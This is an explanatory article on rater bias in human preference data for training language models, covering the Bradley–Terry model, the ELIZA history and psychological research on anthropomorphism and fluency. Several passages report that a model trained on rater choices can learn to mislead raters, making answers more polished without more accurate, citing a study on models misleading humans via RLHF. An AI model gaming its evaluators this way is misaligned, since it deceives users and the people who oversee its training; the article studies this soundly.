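# Rater bias in human preference judgements of fluent language model output

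## What raters are asked to do, and when a preference counts as biased

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgement. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. People then compare its responses, and their choices help determine how the finished assistant answers. A rater is anyone who judges responses in this way, whether a paid crowdworker, an expert, or a visitor who votes on a public comparison site. Rater bias is systematic error in these judgements, as distinct from random variation.

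Raters may be biased towards fluent text, meaning text that is grammatical, coherent and natural, whether or not it is true. Language models write fluently about almost everything, including the things they get wrong. If raters give fluent, confident text more credit than its content deserves, some wrong answers will win comparisons they should lose, and a model trained on those comparisons will learn the raters' mistake. A related suspected bias is that people judge a machine more leniently than a person. The two are easy to confuse, so the evidence for each needs to be defined carefully.

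### From one comparison to a trained assistant

Suppose a user pastes in a forty-page lease and asks who has to pay for a broken boiler. The model writes two responses. The first is just "The landlord", which is correct. The second gives the wrong answer, the tenant, in three tidy paragraphs with headings and a confident summary. A rater compares them and picks one. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice make up a preference pair.

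A rater's opinion is usually more detailed than the record of it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common interface as a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. An early interface at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had eight points and therefore no midpoint for a tie. There, as elsewhere, the developers reduced the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference and a strong one received the same label. Some datasets keep more information. The examples used in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, a 2026 paper, include one or two sentences in which a person explains the choice, which might at least show whether the rater had checked the source material.

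Lambert points out that a response labelled "chosen" is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

Professional workforces produce most of the data for the best-known models, and Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000. Members of the public also supply comparisons. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site where a visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models side by side, and learns the models' names only after voting.

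Human judgement is too slow and expensive to sit inside the training loop, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response raters would choose. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, into two components. Reward modelling turns human rankings into a numerical score. Fine-tuning then makes responses that score well more probable and the others less so. The assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant, many times over. The rater and the lease play no part in this stage. What survives of them is whatever regularity the reward model found in the choices, and if raters tended to pick answers with headings, headings will score. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the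 pairs directly, which leaves the dependence on raters as it was.)

### How much still rests on human choices

Developers now use other signals alongside human choices. When a program can test an answer, they can build the preference pair automatically, ranking a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one, or a poem that follows an instruction to begin every sentence with "g" above one that ignores it. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that preferences are used when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

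That describes the intention well enough, but it leaves out the many tasks that have a right answer and no program to test for it, such as the lease question, summaries, explanations and much advice. For these, developers increasingly use AI judges, language models that compare or score other models' responses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies training with AI judges, using another language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard.

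Developers' own documents show that they still collect human preferences. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company also monitors side-by-side preferences when it tests a new model on a small group of users. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report released with the model, Anthropic says that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, but does not specify whether the preferences came from people or models.

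Lambert says that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In the print edition of his book, from Manning, he describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) holds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and that there is little transparency about the process. These two accounts could both be true.

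Human raters would still influence training after a shift towards AI judges. The two judges in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, for example, learn from preference labels and from the reasons that people wrote for those labels. An assistant trained by such a judge could pick up a human bias even if no rater saw any of its responses.

### A formula for the choice

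The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let u be the value that the rater sees in a response. The chance that the rater chooses response 1 over response 2 is

P(response 1 chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u1 − u2)))

If the two values are equal, the chance is one half, and it approaches one as u1 increases relative to the other value. When developers train a reward model, they replace u with the model's score and adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

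Now let the value have two ingredients:

u = a × correctness + b × polish

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Polish is also 1 or 0 and stands for style, meaning features that can change without changing the claims, such as length, layout, tone and fluency. The weight a reflects how much correctness affects the rater's verdict. It is small if the rater doesn't care about the truth, or cares but cannot determine it. The weight b reflects how much polish affects the verdict.

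A rater with a = 1.0 and b = 0.6 gives the plain, correct answer about the boiler a value of 1.0 and the polished, wrong one 0.6, and so picks the correct answer about 60% of the time. A rater who can hardly check the answers, with a = 0.1 and the same liking for polish, gives them values of 0.1 and 0.6, and picks the correct one only about 38% of the time. In a pool with equal numbers of both kinds of rater, the correct answer would get about 49% of the votes and narrowly lose.

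The numbers are invented, but two further raters bring out what such percentages can and cannot show.

| Rater | a | b | Plain correct answer beats polished wrong one | Correct answer beats wrong one, equal polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, likes polish | 1.0 | 0.6 | 60% | 73% |
| Can hardly check, likes polish | 0.1 | 0.6 | 38% | 52% |
| Can hardly check, indifferent to polish | 0.1 | 0 | 52% | 52% |
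| Checks, prizes polish | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38% | 73% |

Ignorance alone never makes raters choose the correct answer less than half the time. If raters can hardly check the answers and don't care about polish, their votes are noisy, but a few thousand of them would reveal a small preference for the correct answer. If raters also like polish, collecting more votes makes matters worse, because the wrong verdict then looks more certain.

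The two raters who arrive at 38% do so for different reasons. One cannot tell which answer is right, while the other can but still prefers the polished one. Their votes on the boiler question are indistinguishable. To tell the raters apart, an investigator needs pairs of equally polished answers and must know independently which answer in each pair is correct. Ordinary preference data don't include that information.

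A small value of *a* does not necessarily mean that the rater was careless. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). For programming tasks, they recruited computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience. In a pilot, these raters ran an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, while the benchmark supplies about 34 per problem. The raters were trying, and were offered a cash bonus for being right, but they still left much of what makes a program correct unchecked.

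Lambert and others criticize the formula, even though it underlies most of the practice he teaches. It assumes that each response has one stable value for the rater. But people's preferences drift while they work and depend on how the question is framed. With complicated material, preferences can even be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Factors outside the text can also affect judgements. For example, users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. So a and b are best treated as notation for distinguishing influences, rather than as two fixed quantities in a rater's head.

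### When a preference is a mistake

People may reasonably want clear, well-organised prose. If two answers about the boiler are both correct, the one that cites the clause and explains it in order is more useful to a worried tenant, and a rater who prefers it has made no error. In poems and greetings, style may be most of what there is to judge. A large b is therefore not evidence of bias by itself.

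A preference becomes evidence of bias once there is a criterion that the choice was supposed to serve. A rater who picks a polished wrong answer has made an error if asked which answer is correct, however sincerely they liked it, but may be expressing taste if asked which they prefer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used both kinds of task. One group of crowdworkers scored responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group answered yes or no to specific questions, such as whether a response was factually incorrect. The first group could legitimately reward a confident tone, but the same liking would be a source of mistakes when judging whether a response was factually incorrect.

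Real instructions tend to sit somewhere between these two. According to Lambert, OpenAI gave the labellers of InstructGPT, an early assistant model, pages of guidance on how to rank responses as helpful, truthful and harmless. The rater then has to weigh several criteria in a single choice. That choice hides the trade-offs the rater made, a complaint Hosking and colleagues make about overall scores. If the tidy answer wins, a developer cannot tell whether the rater thought it was true or thought it was false but helpful.

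A seemingly harmless taste for detail can lead raters to reward claims they have not checked. In an invented example from Lambert's lecture, one response to a question about the capital of France gives just "Paris", while the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator in the example prefers the longer response, but a rater who makes that choice without looking up the date has rewarded an extra factual claim without knowing whether it is true.

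Style can also cause an error by changing how a rater judges other qualities. A rater may sincerely try to assess only accuracy and still judge a polished answer more accurate because of its polish. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one good quality of a thing raises the judgement of its other qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspect something similar in their crowdworkers, who may form an opinion of a response at first glance and then find more errors in the responses they have already decided are bad. In the formula, polish would then count twice, once directly and once by raising the rater's judgement of correctness.

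Polish is sometimes good evidence that an answer is correct. If well-written answers are more often right, a rater with three minutes and no other information can reasonably rely on the writing. This reasoning weakens when developers train a model to produce whatever raters reward, because the model can then learn to make its answers more polished without making them more accurate.

When the criterion is truth, measuring rater bias requires someone to establish the truth independently of the raters. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, which experts working without a time limit typically establish; what individual people approve under time pressure; and the score that training uses in place of those people's approval. Bias is a systematic gap between the first and second quantities. One useful measure is the false positive rate,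 the share of wrong responses that raters accept as correct.

### Three explanations of the same vote

If the criterion is truth and the rater has picked the three tidy paragraphs that name the tenant, there are at least three explanations, each with a different remedy.

The rater may over-attribute, crediting the model with more understanding or knowledge than it has. For example, a rater might assume that the model has read and understood all of a forty-page document, and defer to it as they would to a solicitor. When the program's own words prompt this belief, it is usually called the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chat program.

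Alternatively, raters may treat fluency as a substitute for checking. The answer reads smoothly and sounds confident, so the rater doesn't open the lease. This explanation doesn't depend on the author being a machine, and the same rater would also accept an equally smooth paragraph from a letting agent without checking it.

The rater may instead apply a lower standard to a machine than to a person. This rater notices that the answer cites no clause and has some doubts about it, but passes it as good enough for a computer, even though they would reject the same three paragraphs from a solicitor.

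When people say that raters are "lowering their standards for fluency", they sometimes mean that raters demand less proof when writing is fluent, whoever wrote it. They may also mean that raters require only fluency from a machine. Evidence for one reading is not evidence for the other, because only the second depends on who the author is.

An experimenter can distinguish between the explanations by changing one thing at a time. One experiment shows raters the same text under a human name and then under a machine's. If raters are relying on fluency, the label should make little difference. If they apply a lower standard to machines, or credit the machine with more knowledge than the named human, they should accept the text more often under the machine's name. The experimenter can tell these two apart by asking whether the text is accurate, since over-attributing raters will say it is, while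 lenient raters will admit to doubts. Another experiment keeps the author the same and gives raters more time and a marked-up copy of the lease. That should help raters who had been relying on fluency, but do little for those who had seen the fault and let it go.

Preference pairs are poor at detecting this last kind of leniency. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference u1 − u2, so if a rater adds the same allowance to both responses because a machine wrote them, the allowance cancels and the probability of each choice does not change. A blanket belief in the machine's knowledge cancels in the same way. To detect either, researchers need raters to accept or reject single responses, or to compare responses with human work. Leniency does affect pairwise choices if the rater cares less about a machine's errors, since that lowers a. But the lenient rater's votes then look the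 same as those of someone who had no time to read the lease.

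## What ELIZA's users were reported to believe

The suspicion that a machine's words lead people to credit it with understanding dates from ELIZA, a very simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. ELIZA is usually said to have persuaded ordinary people that it understood them. The evidence for this is mainly a few remarks by Weizenbaum himself, and other people have explained the same behaviour without supposing that ELIZA's users believed anything false. If the usual account is true, it is a problem for anyone who relies on raters, since today's models write far better than ELIZA did.

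### How the program made a reply

A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and ELIZA typed a reply. ELIZA took its keywords and rules from a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, made it respond roughly like a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, whose therapists encourage patients to talk by reflecting their own words back to them.

ELIZA scanned the user's sentence for keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. It split the sentence according to a pattern listed under that keyword, then assembled a reply from the pieces and some stock words (Weizenbaum, 1966). The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

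In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "My mother takes care of me." The program swapped the pronouns as it scanned the line, producing "your mother takes care of you". The keyword was "my". The first pattern under that keyword matches "your" followed at some point by a word that the script tags as a family member, and it divides the sentence into five parts.

| Part | What the pattern accepts | Words found |
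|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any words, or none | none |
| 2 | "your" | your |
| 3 | Any words, or none | none |
| 4 | A family word | mother |
| 5 | Any words, or none | takes care of you |

The program took the words "Who else in your family" from a template and copied part 5 onto the end. "Who else in your family takes care of you" sounds like something an attentive listener would ask. At the same point in the conversation, the program would have responded to "My mother gave birth to me in Ohio" with "Who else in your family gave birth to you in Ohio".

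That pattern had four templates, which the program used in turn. The woman in the sample conversation triggers it four times, and the replies are "Tell me more about your family", the question about who else takes care of her, "Your father", and "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". The replies follow the order of the templates in the script that Weizenbaum printed as an appendix, but a reader might see a therapist moving patiently from the family in general to one troubling parent.

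If a sentence contained no keyword, the program typed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. At the end of the sample conversation, the woman types "Bullies", and the program replies by asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. "Bullies" wasn't on its keyword list, so it used a reworked copy it had stored of her earlier sentence about the boyfriend. Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that any continuity readers had noticed in the conversation was illusory, except in this last reply. But even there, the program had no information connecting bullies with boyfriends, so it is the reader who makes the connection.

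Weizenbaum chose a therapist's role because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. A tenant who asks a solicitor who must pay for a broken boiler would not be satisfied with "Tell me about your boiler".

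The script contained a little knowledge. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because he thought people who complain about everybody usually have someone particular in mind. The program could therefore answer "I know everybody laughed at me" with "Who in particular are you thinking of". This was a reasonable guess, but Weizenbaum had made it in advance for every user. The user supplied most of the rest, including much of the good English in the replies.

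### What Weizenbaum saw and wrote down

Weizenbaum devoted one sentence of the 1966 paper to what users believed, writing that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not report how many subjects reacted this way, how many people had tried the program, what he had told them beforehand or what finally convinced the doubters. He called their reaction a striking form of Turing's test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by its written answers. He then asked what experimental design would make the test more rigorous, so he evidently did not consider his observation a measurement.

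Mistaking ELIZA for a person is different from the mistake that raters are likely to make. In the mid-1960s very few people had held a typed conversation with a computer, so someone who got sensible replies on a typewriter might reasonably have suspected a human operator in another room. A rater usually knows that a model wrote the response, but could still misjudge the model's knowledge. Weizenbaum distinguished these two possibilities. He imagined an experiment in which subjects think a person is typing, then asked what a subject who had been told the truth would come to believe about the machine.

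Weizenbaum came closest to describing what users believed in a story about his secretary. In his 1967 paper, he wrote that she had watched him work on the program over a long period and one day asked to try it. He noted, "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine." After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding.

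In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that he had been startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR, and by how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it. He had not realised that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024).

The details of the story also changed. In 1967, Weizenbaum wrote that trying the program was the secretary's idea. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he says that he invited her to his office and sat her down at the keyboard, and that he was looking over her shoulder to make sure everything was working.

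If this happened as Weizenbaum described it, he saw his secretary type a few sentences while he read them, and heard her ask him to leave. He did not report what she typed or what she thought of the replies. Rebecca Roach points out in The Conversation's *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history* that only one side of the story survives. "Delusional" is Weizenbaum's inference, and a rather bold one. If a delusion is a false belief, he does not identify one, because the only belief about the program that he attributes to her is that it was a machine, which is true. She may have thought it understood her, or she may equally have been writing something private and wanted her boss to stop reading it.

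The published sample conversation is not much better as evidence about users. Berry and Ciston compared it with earlier versions, including one from March 1965 in Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. In that version the woman hopes to get along with her father, but by 1966 it is her mother. Handwritten edits show that he tidied the text before publication, and Berry and Ciston think it likely that he combined several conversations. Their team even discussed whether the woman in the conversation, or the secretary, was a fictional or composite character. (In August 2024 they added that they were now highly confident of the secretary's real name. Later writers often assume that she was also the woman in the sample conversation, which nobody has established.)

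Lane, Hay and colleagues found a printout of most of the original ELIZA's code in Weizenbaum's archive and got the program running again on an emulated IBM 7094, the model of computer he used (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). Their version is open source, so anyone can check what the program would reply to a given sentence, but this can't show what a user in 1966 thought of the reply.

In a 1972 interview with the writer Pamela McCorduck, quoted by Berry and Ciston, Weizenbaum complained about psychiatrists around Cambridge who were "instant converts" and kept urging him to develop the program for psychiatric use. A psychiatrist can think that a program would help patients to talk without thinking that it understands them, so this enthusiasm is not necessarily more damning than the secretary's, even though the psychiatrists were experts in the kind of conversation that ELIZA imitated. Weizenbaum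 also met caution from a group of psychiatrists at Massachusetts General Hospital.

### The effect gets a name

The reaction that Weizenbaum described became known as the ELIZA effect. In *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols", especially words, that computers have strung together. His example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" after a transaction. A naive observer might take this for gratitude, although it is only a string of characters that a programmer put there in advance.

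The sociologist Sherry Turkle used the term "ELIZA effect" more broadly. She described it in 1997, in a passage that Berry and Ciston set beside Hofstadter's definition, as a general tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. In her account, people project their own complexity onto a program after very little interaction.

The important words in Hofstadter's definition are "than is warranted". The cash machine is an easy case because attributing any gratitude to it is obviously unwarranted. Hofstadter's naive observer is imaginary, so the example is an illustration rather than a finding. With a program that does something useful, a critic has to decide how much understanding is warranted before accusing anyone of seeing too much.

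Weizenbaum was more willing to credit his programs with understanding than his later reputation suggests. In 1967 he argued that there is no absolute test of understanding, even between people. He wrote that people understand one another to within acceptable tolerances, which depend on the purpose of the conversation, and that they feel understood when the other party asks relevant questions and eventually answers their question or solves their problem. He concluded that, by such criteria, the conversations in his paper justified the claim that his programs had "understood what they were being told". One of these conversations was with a newer version of ELIZA that could work out the area of a ball after checking with the user that a ball is a sphere.

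If Weizenbaum could say that his programs understood in this limited sense, his secretary could too. A user who said "it understood me" might have meant, correctly, that the replies were relevant enough to continue the conversation. The same ambiguity affects any later study that asks people whether a machine "understands" and counts each "yes" as an error.

### Tact, play and privacy

Turkle had already written about ELIZA in *The Second Self* (1984). Some of the users she described tried hard to trick the program and expose it as a mere machine. Many more avoided questions that they knew would make it produce nonsense. Turkle thought they wanted to preserve the illusion that ELIZA could respond to them.

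This fits poorly with the usual story, because users cannot avoid the questions that would break a program unless they have some idea of where it breaks. Those of Turkle's users who took the most care to preserve the illusion must therefore have known quite a lot about the program's limits. They could still have believed that it understood some of what they said. Weizenbaum compared ELIZA to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and politely asks how long you have been very unhappy these days. People talking to such a foreigner keep their sentences simple and still believe that some of what they say is understood.

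Some of Weizenbaum's own subjects had a more mundane reason for being helpful, which was that they were following instructions. He reports in the 1967 paper that newcomers to DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were really conversing with one, and under no circumstances to leave that role. When they did leave it, the replies quickly deteriorated. Because these subjects had been told to pretend, their behaving as though they were talking to a psychiatrist is very little evidence of what they believed. Weizenbaum does not say how many of the people who startled him had received these instructions.

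Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a scholar of computational media, goes further than Turkle in a 2008 essay on the ELIZA effect. He calls the illusion paper-thin and argues that longer sessions usually turn into play. Users either try to make the program say ridiculous things or try to help it stay coherent, much the same division that Turkle drew. On his account, the helpful users are taking part in a fiction and suspend disbelief as a theatre audience does, without being deceived.

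The two accounts differ mainly about users' motives, and a transcript of a session would look the same under either. To separate play from belief, an observer would have to ask users about the program after the session, or see whether they acted on anything it had told them. A theatregoer may weep at a death on stage but does not call an ambulance, because she knows the death is not real. Neither Weizenbaum's papers nor his story about the secretary includes a comparable test. Play explains the long sessions that Wardrip-Fruin has in mind better than it explains some other reports. The secretary had typed only a few sentences, and the subjects who were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human seem to have been mistaken.

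Miriam Weizenbaum, Joseph's daughter, said in an interview for 99% Invisible that her father's telling of the story about the secretary had always struck her as arrogant, because he presented the secretary's behaviour as proof of stupidity. She saw it as proof of humanity, because the secretary needed so much to put her feelings somewhere that she was willing to use a program. Miriam Weizenbaum did not claim to know what the secretary believed, and her reading is as much an interpretation as her father's. But it explains why someone who knew she was typing to a machine would want to be alone with it.

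Jeff Shrager, who has written a history of the program, also resists describing users as deluded. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that the illusion depends on how people ordinarily assign meaning to whatever they hear or read. They do this all the time, sometimes get it wrong, and usually correct themselves when it matters. Weizenbaum similarly wrote in the 1960s that a speaker attributes background knowledge and insight to the other party, and that this impression may be illusory even when both parties are human.

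Weizenbaum thought that people's impression of the program could eventually break down. His 1966 paper treats the attributions as the speaker's own contribution to the conversation. He wrote that a reply that is hard to interpret may at first improve the speaker's opinion of the other party, because the speaker invents a clever reason for it. If the reasons become too far-fetched or contradict one another, the whole image may collapse. He gave no data for this prediction, but if he was right, people asked to judge text quickly could credit a confusing answer with hidden depth and not notice in time that it made no sense.

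### The measurements that nobody published

Weizenbaum had once suggested, with some sarcasm, how to score a program's power to fool people. Shrager reproduces the passage from a 1962 article about a program that played the board game gomoku. Whoever writes an "artificially intelligent" program, Weizenbaum wrote there, is setting out to fool some observers for some time, and one can measure the success as

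success = percentage of observers fooled × time until they catch on

The joke contains a usable measure, the share of users a program fools multiplied by how long it fools them. A program that fools 40% of its users for ten minutes gets the same score as one that fools 10% for forty minutes, which suggests reporting the two factors separately. Weizenbaum's 1966 and 1967 papers report neither for ELIZA.

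Shrager's main claim is that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, and that it became famous as a chatbot by accident. The title of the 1966 paper supports this claim, since it calls ELIZA a program for the study of communication between man and machine. So does an outline in Weizenbaum's archive for a paper he never finished, in which he planned experiments on cases where people feel understood although the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said. According to Shrager, Weizenbaum never used ELIZA for such research himself.

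A team of three at Massachusetts General Hospital ran Weizenbaum's program with a slightly different script and published their work in 1967. They valued the program because it held one side of a conversation constant, which let them study how the human side varied. Shrager notes that they weren't explicitly studying how users interpreted the machine. But they complained that its plausible conversation often led to disputes about whether the computer was intelligent, which distracted people from its uses in research. Evidently, some of the people who saw those conversations doubted that it was. Shrager's history does not record how many people took each side.

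The sociologist Harold Garfinkel came closer to Weizenbaum's question. He was interested in how a conversation with a computer exploits the habits people rely on when they talk to each other. These habits oblige the human to make sense of the program's replies, and can also make the conversation feel authentic. Garfinkel never published this research. Investigators have since found transcripts of the hospital team's sessions in his archive, along with the script, and have shown that the script reproduces the program's side of the conversations exactly. The transcripts should show how much real users helped the program along, but they can't show how many of those users believed it understood them unless somebody also wrote down what the users said about it afterwards.

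Stories from later years are even harder to use as evidence, because many of them are not about Weizenbaum's program. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote his own version soon after the 1966 paper appeared, and it spread through universities over the ARPAnet. The public mostly used a third version, a couple of pages of code that a hobbyist magazine printed in 1977. By then, "ELIZA's users" included people who had typed in the whole program themselves and almost certainly knew how simple it was.

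Even if any of these researchers had recorded their users' beliefs, they would have learned little about how people grade answers. ELIZA's question "Who else in your family takes care of you" is neither true nor false. A user could find it apt or irritating but could not wrongly accept it as correct, so ELIZA has no false positive rate. Later experimenters have used ELIZA as a baseline in Turing tests, which measure whether judges take it for a person, not whether they trust what it tells them.

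Weizenbaum linked feeling understood to trusting an answer. In 1966 he wrote that ELIZA showed how easily a program could maintain an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". He saw a certain danger in this, as people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. He was right to say "perhaps", because DOCTOR offered no judgements for anyone to trust. Its users did supply a good reason for the remark about boats, and a rater might similarly supply the missing argument in a vague paragraph about the lease. Testing whether raters do this requires experiments in which the answers can be wrong.

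## Why fluent text might earn more credit than it deserves

Nobody measured what ELIZA's users believed, but psychologists have since proposed several reasons why people might give a fluent machine too much credit. Most of their evidence comes from research on pets, gadgets, print and sound. They disagree about whether a rater might see the machine as a kind of person, follow social habits without believing anything about the machine, mistake ease of reading for truth, or assume that good prose comes from a good mind. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspects instead that people have come to expect less.

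### Seeing a person in the machine

Anthropomorphism means crediting something nonhuman with human characteristics, such as intentions or feelings. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) attribute it to three factors in *On seeing human*. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret whatever resembles them. They also want to understand and predict the things around them (effectance motivation), and they want company.

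Small cues can be enough to make people apply what they know about humans to something that isn't human. Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's research, gives eyes and a voice as examples. If those are enough, good first-person English from a language model should be more than enough.

Evidence for the two motives is mixed. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports that the wish to understand and control things increases anthropomorphism, and that people are more inclined to see a mind in a device that misbehaves. This fits Weizenbaum's remark that a puzzling reply may at first raise the user's opinion of the program. It fits less well with the suspicion that fluent text earns undeserved credit, because a smooth answer gives the rater nothing to puzzle over.

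*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* describes experiments in which people who felt cut off from others saw more thoughtfulness and sympathy in pets, and in which reminders of social ties reduced anthropomorphism. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* reports that, in a sample of 217 adults, lonelier people also anthropomorphized more. But so did people with more social ties, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

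Even if the theory is right and raters see a person in the machine, they may not trust what it writes, because people are often wrong about subjects such as leases. A rater who thinks of the model as a friendly acquaintance might trust it less than a reference book, so the theory explains over-attribution only if raters also imagine that the person is an expert.

### Social rules without belief

Raters may give a model's text too much credit without believing anything about the machine. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review experiments in which people applied social rules to computers, such as politeness and returning favours, and argue that they did so mindlessly. In one result, people thought that a specialist television set provided better content than a generalist one. Similarly, a developer who presents a model as a legal assistant might raise the ratings of its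 answer about the boiler, even if the answer stays the same.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, explains the reasoning behind the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory. For almost all of human history, only living creatures produced rich social behaviour, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to it. A computer that praises someone gives a similar cue, which triggers a similar reaction. Since brains evolve slowly, a few decades of living with computers should not change this reaction.

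Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new. Heyselaar repeated a well-known politeness experiment with 132 people, where the original had ten in each condition, and found no effect. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* likewise finds none in people aged 18 to 29, although those aged 43 to 51 still responded to computers socially. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the effect to hold for language models because they are still emerging, but it has not shown this. Paid raters who read model responses all day are also unlikely to find them novel.

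It is not entirely clear how this theory differs from anthropomorphism. In a 1992 talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass described his results as showing that people who knew computers well anthropomorphized them. By 2000, Nass and Moon defined anthropomorphism as a sincere belief that the machine has human qualities, and so held that it could not explain the results. Nass and Byron Reeves also claimed that anthropomorphism takes effort and tends to stop when people are tired or distracted. In Epley's theory, however, people automatically use what they know about humans. An experimenter could still ask raters whether they think the model has a mind. If they say no and are polite to it anyway, Nass and Moon have the better explanation.

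### Easy to read, easy to believe

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to take in. A claim tends to feel easy if the reader has met it before, if it is coherent, or if it fits what the reader already knows, and each of these is some reason to think it true. Clear print also tends to make a claim feel easy, but it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. People notice the ease more readily than its cause, so clear print can make a claim seem true.

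Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some printed in black on white and others in yellow on white. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people judged the yellow statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and judged the black ones true more often than that, whether or not they were true. The same paper notes that little research has been done on the look of a text, compared with the large literature on repetition.

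The repetition effect is the more reliable finding. Many experimenters have found that people are more likely to call a statement true if they have seen it before. Fazio and colleagues found this even for claims that people had the knowledge to reject, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, although *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since re-examined how knowledge affects the illusion. But repetition might not work by making statements easier to process. *Illusory implications* contrasts this fluency explanation with an older one from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people believe any idea they entertain and must then make an effort to reject it. If Gilbert is right, a long response full of unchecked claims can mislead raters even when it is badly written.

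Some other findings have proved fragile. Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2025) reported, according to a summary reproduced on Language Log, that listeners judged speakers less intelligent, credible and employable when a poor microphone made them sound tinny. *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) describes a preregistered repeat of part of this study with 248 people. Listeners rated their likelihood of hiring the speaker at an average of 68 out of 100 for the clear recording and 67 for the tinny one. The replication has not been peer reviewed, it differed from the original in several ways, such as pooling human and synthetic voices, and its data do not rule out a small effect.

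Barnstone's listeners rated the human voice at 74 and the synthetic one at 59 for the same words. This does not suggest leniency towards machines, though the synthetic voice may have scored lower because it is unusual in a job application.

Researchers also disagree about how well people can discount the feeling of ease. In many experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared once people realised that something irrelevant, such as a poor font, was making a text hard to read. But in *Dialing in to Digital Disruption*, Brown, McLennan and colleagues found that the audio quality of recordings in a simulated court affected people's judgements of the speakers, even though they had been warned about it before listening.

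Ease adds to the effect of other information rather than replacing it. In *Make It Short and Easy*, simple usernames increased people's trust in online sellers on top of the effect of the sellers' reputations. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that ease makes people value something more if it supports a belief they would like to hold, and less if it supports an unwelcome one. On this account, a tenant would resent a fluent answer saying that they must pay for the boiler, but a hired rater with no stake in the answer would have no such reason to resist it.

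A larger difficulty in applying this research to language models is that the experimenters mostly varied print, sound or repetition, not the quality of the prose. Fluent text isn't always easy to process. If the question is about a lease, the answer "The landlord" takes less effort to read than three tidy paragraphs with headings, so a simple version of the theory predicts that raters will prefer the short, correct answer. If they prefer the paragraphs, either they found them easier than they expected text about a lease to be, or they were judging by something other than ease.

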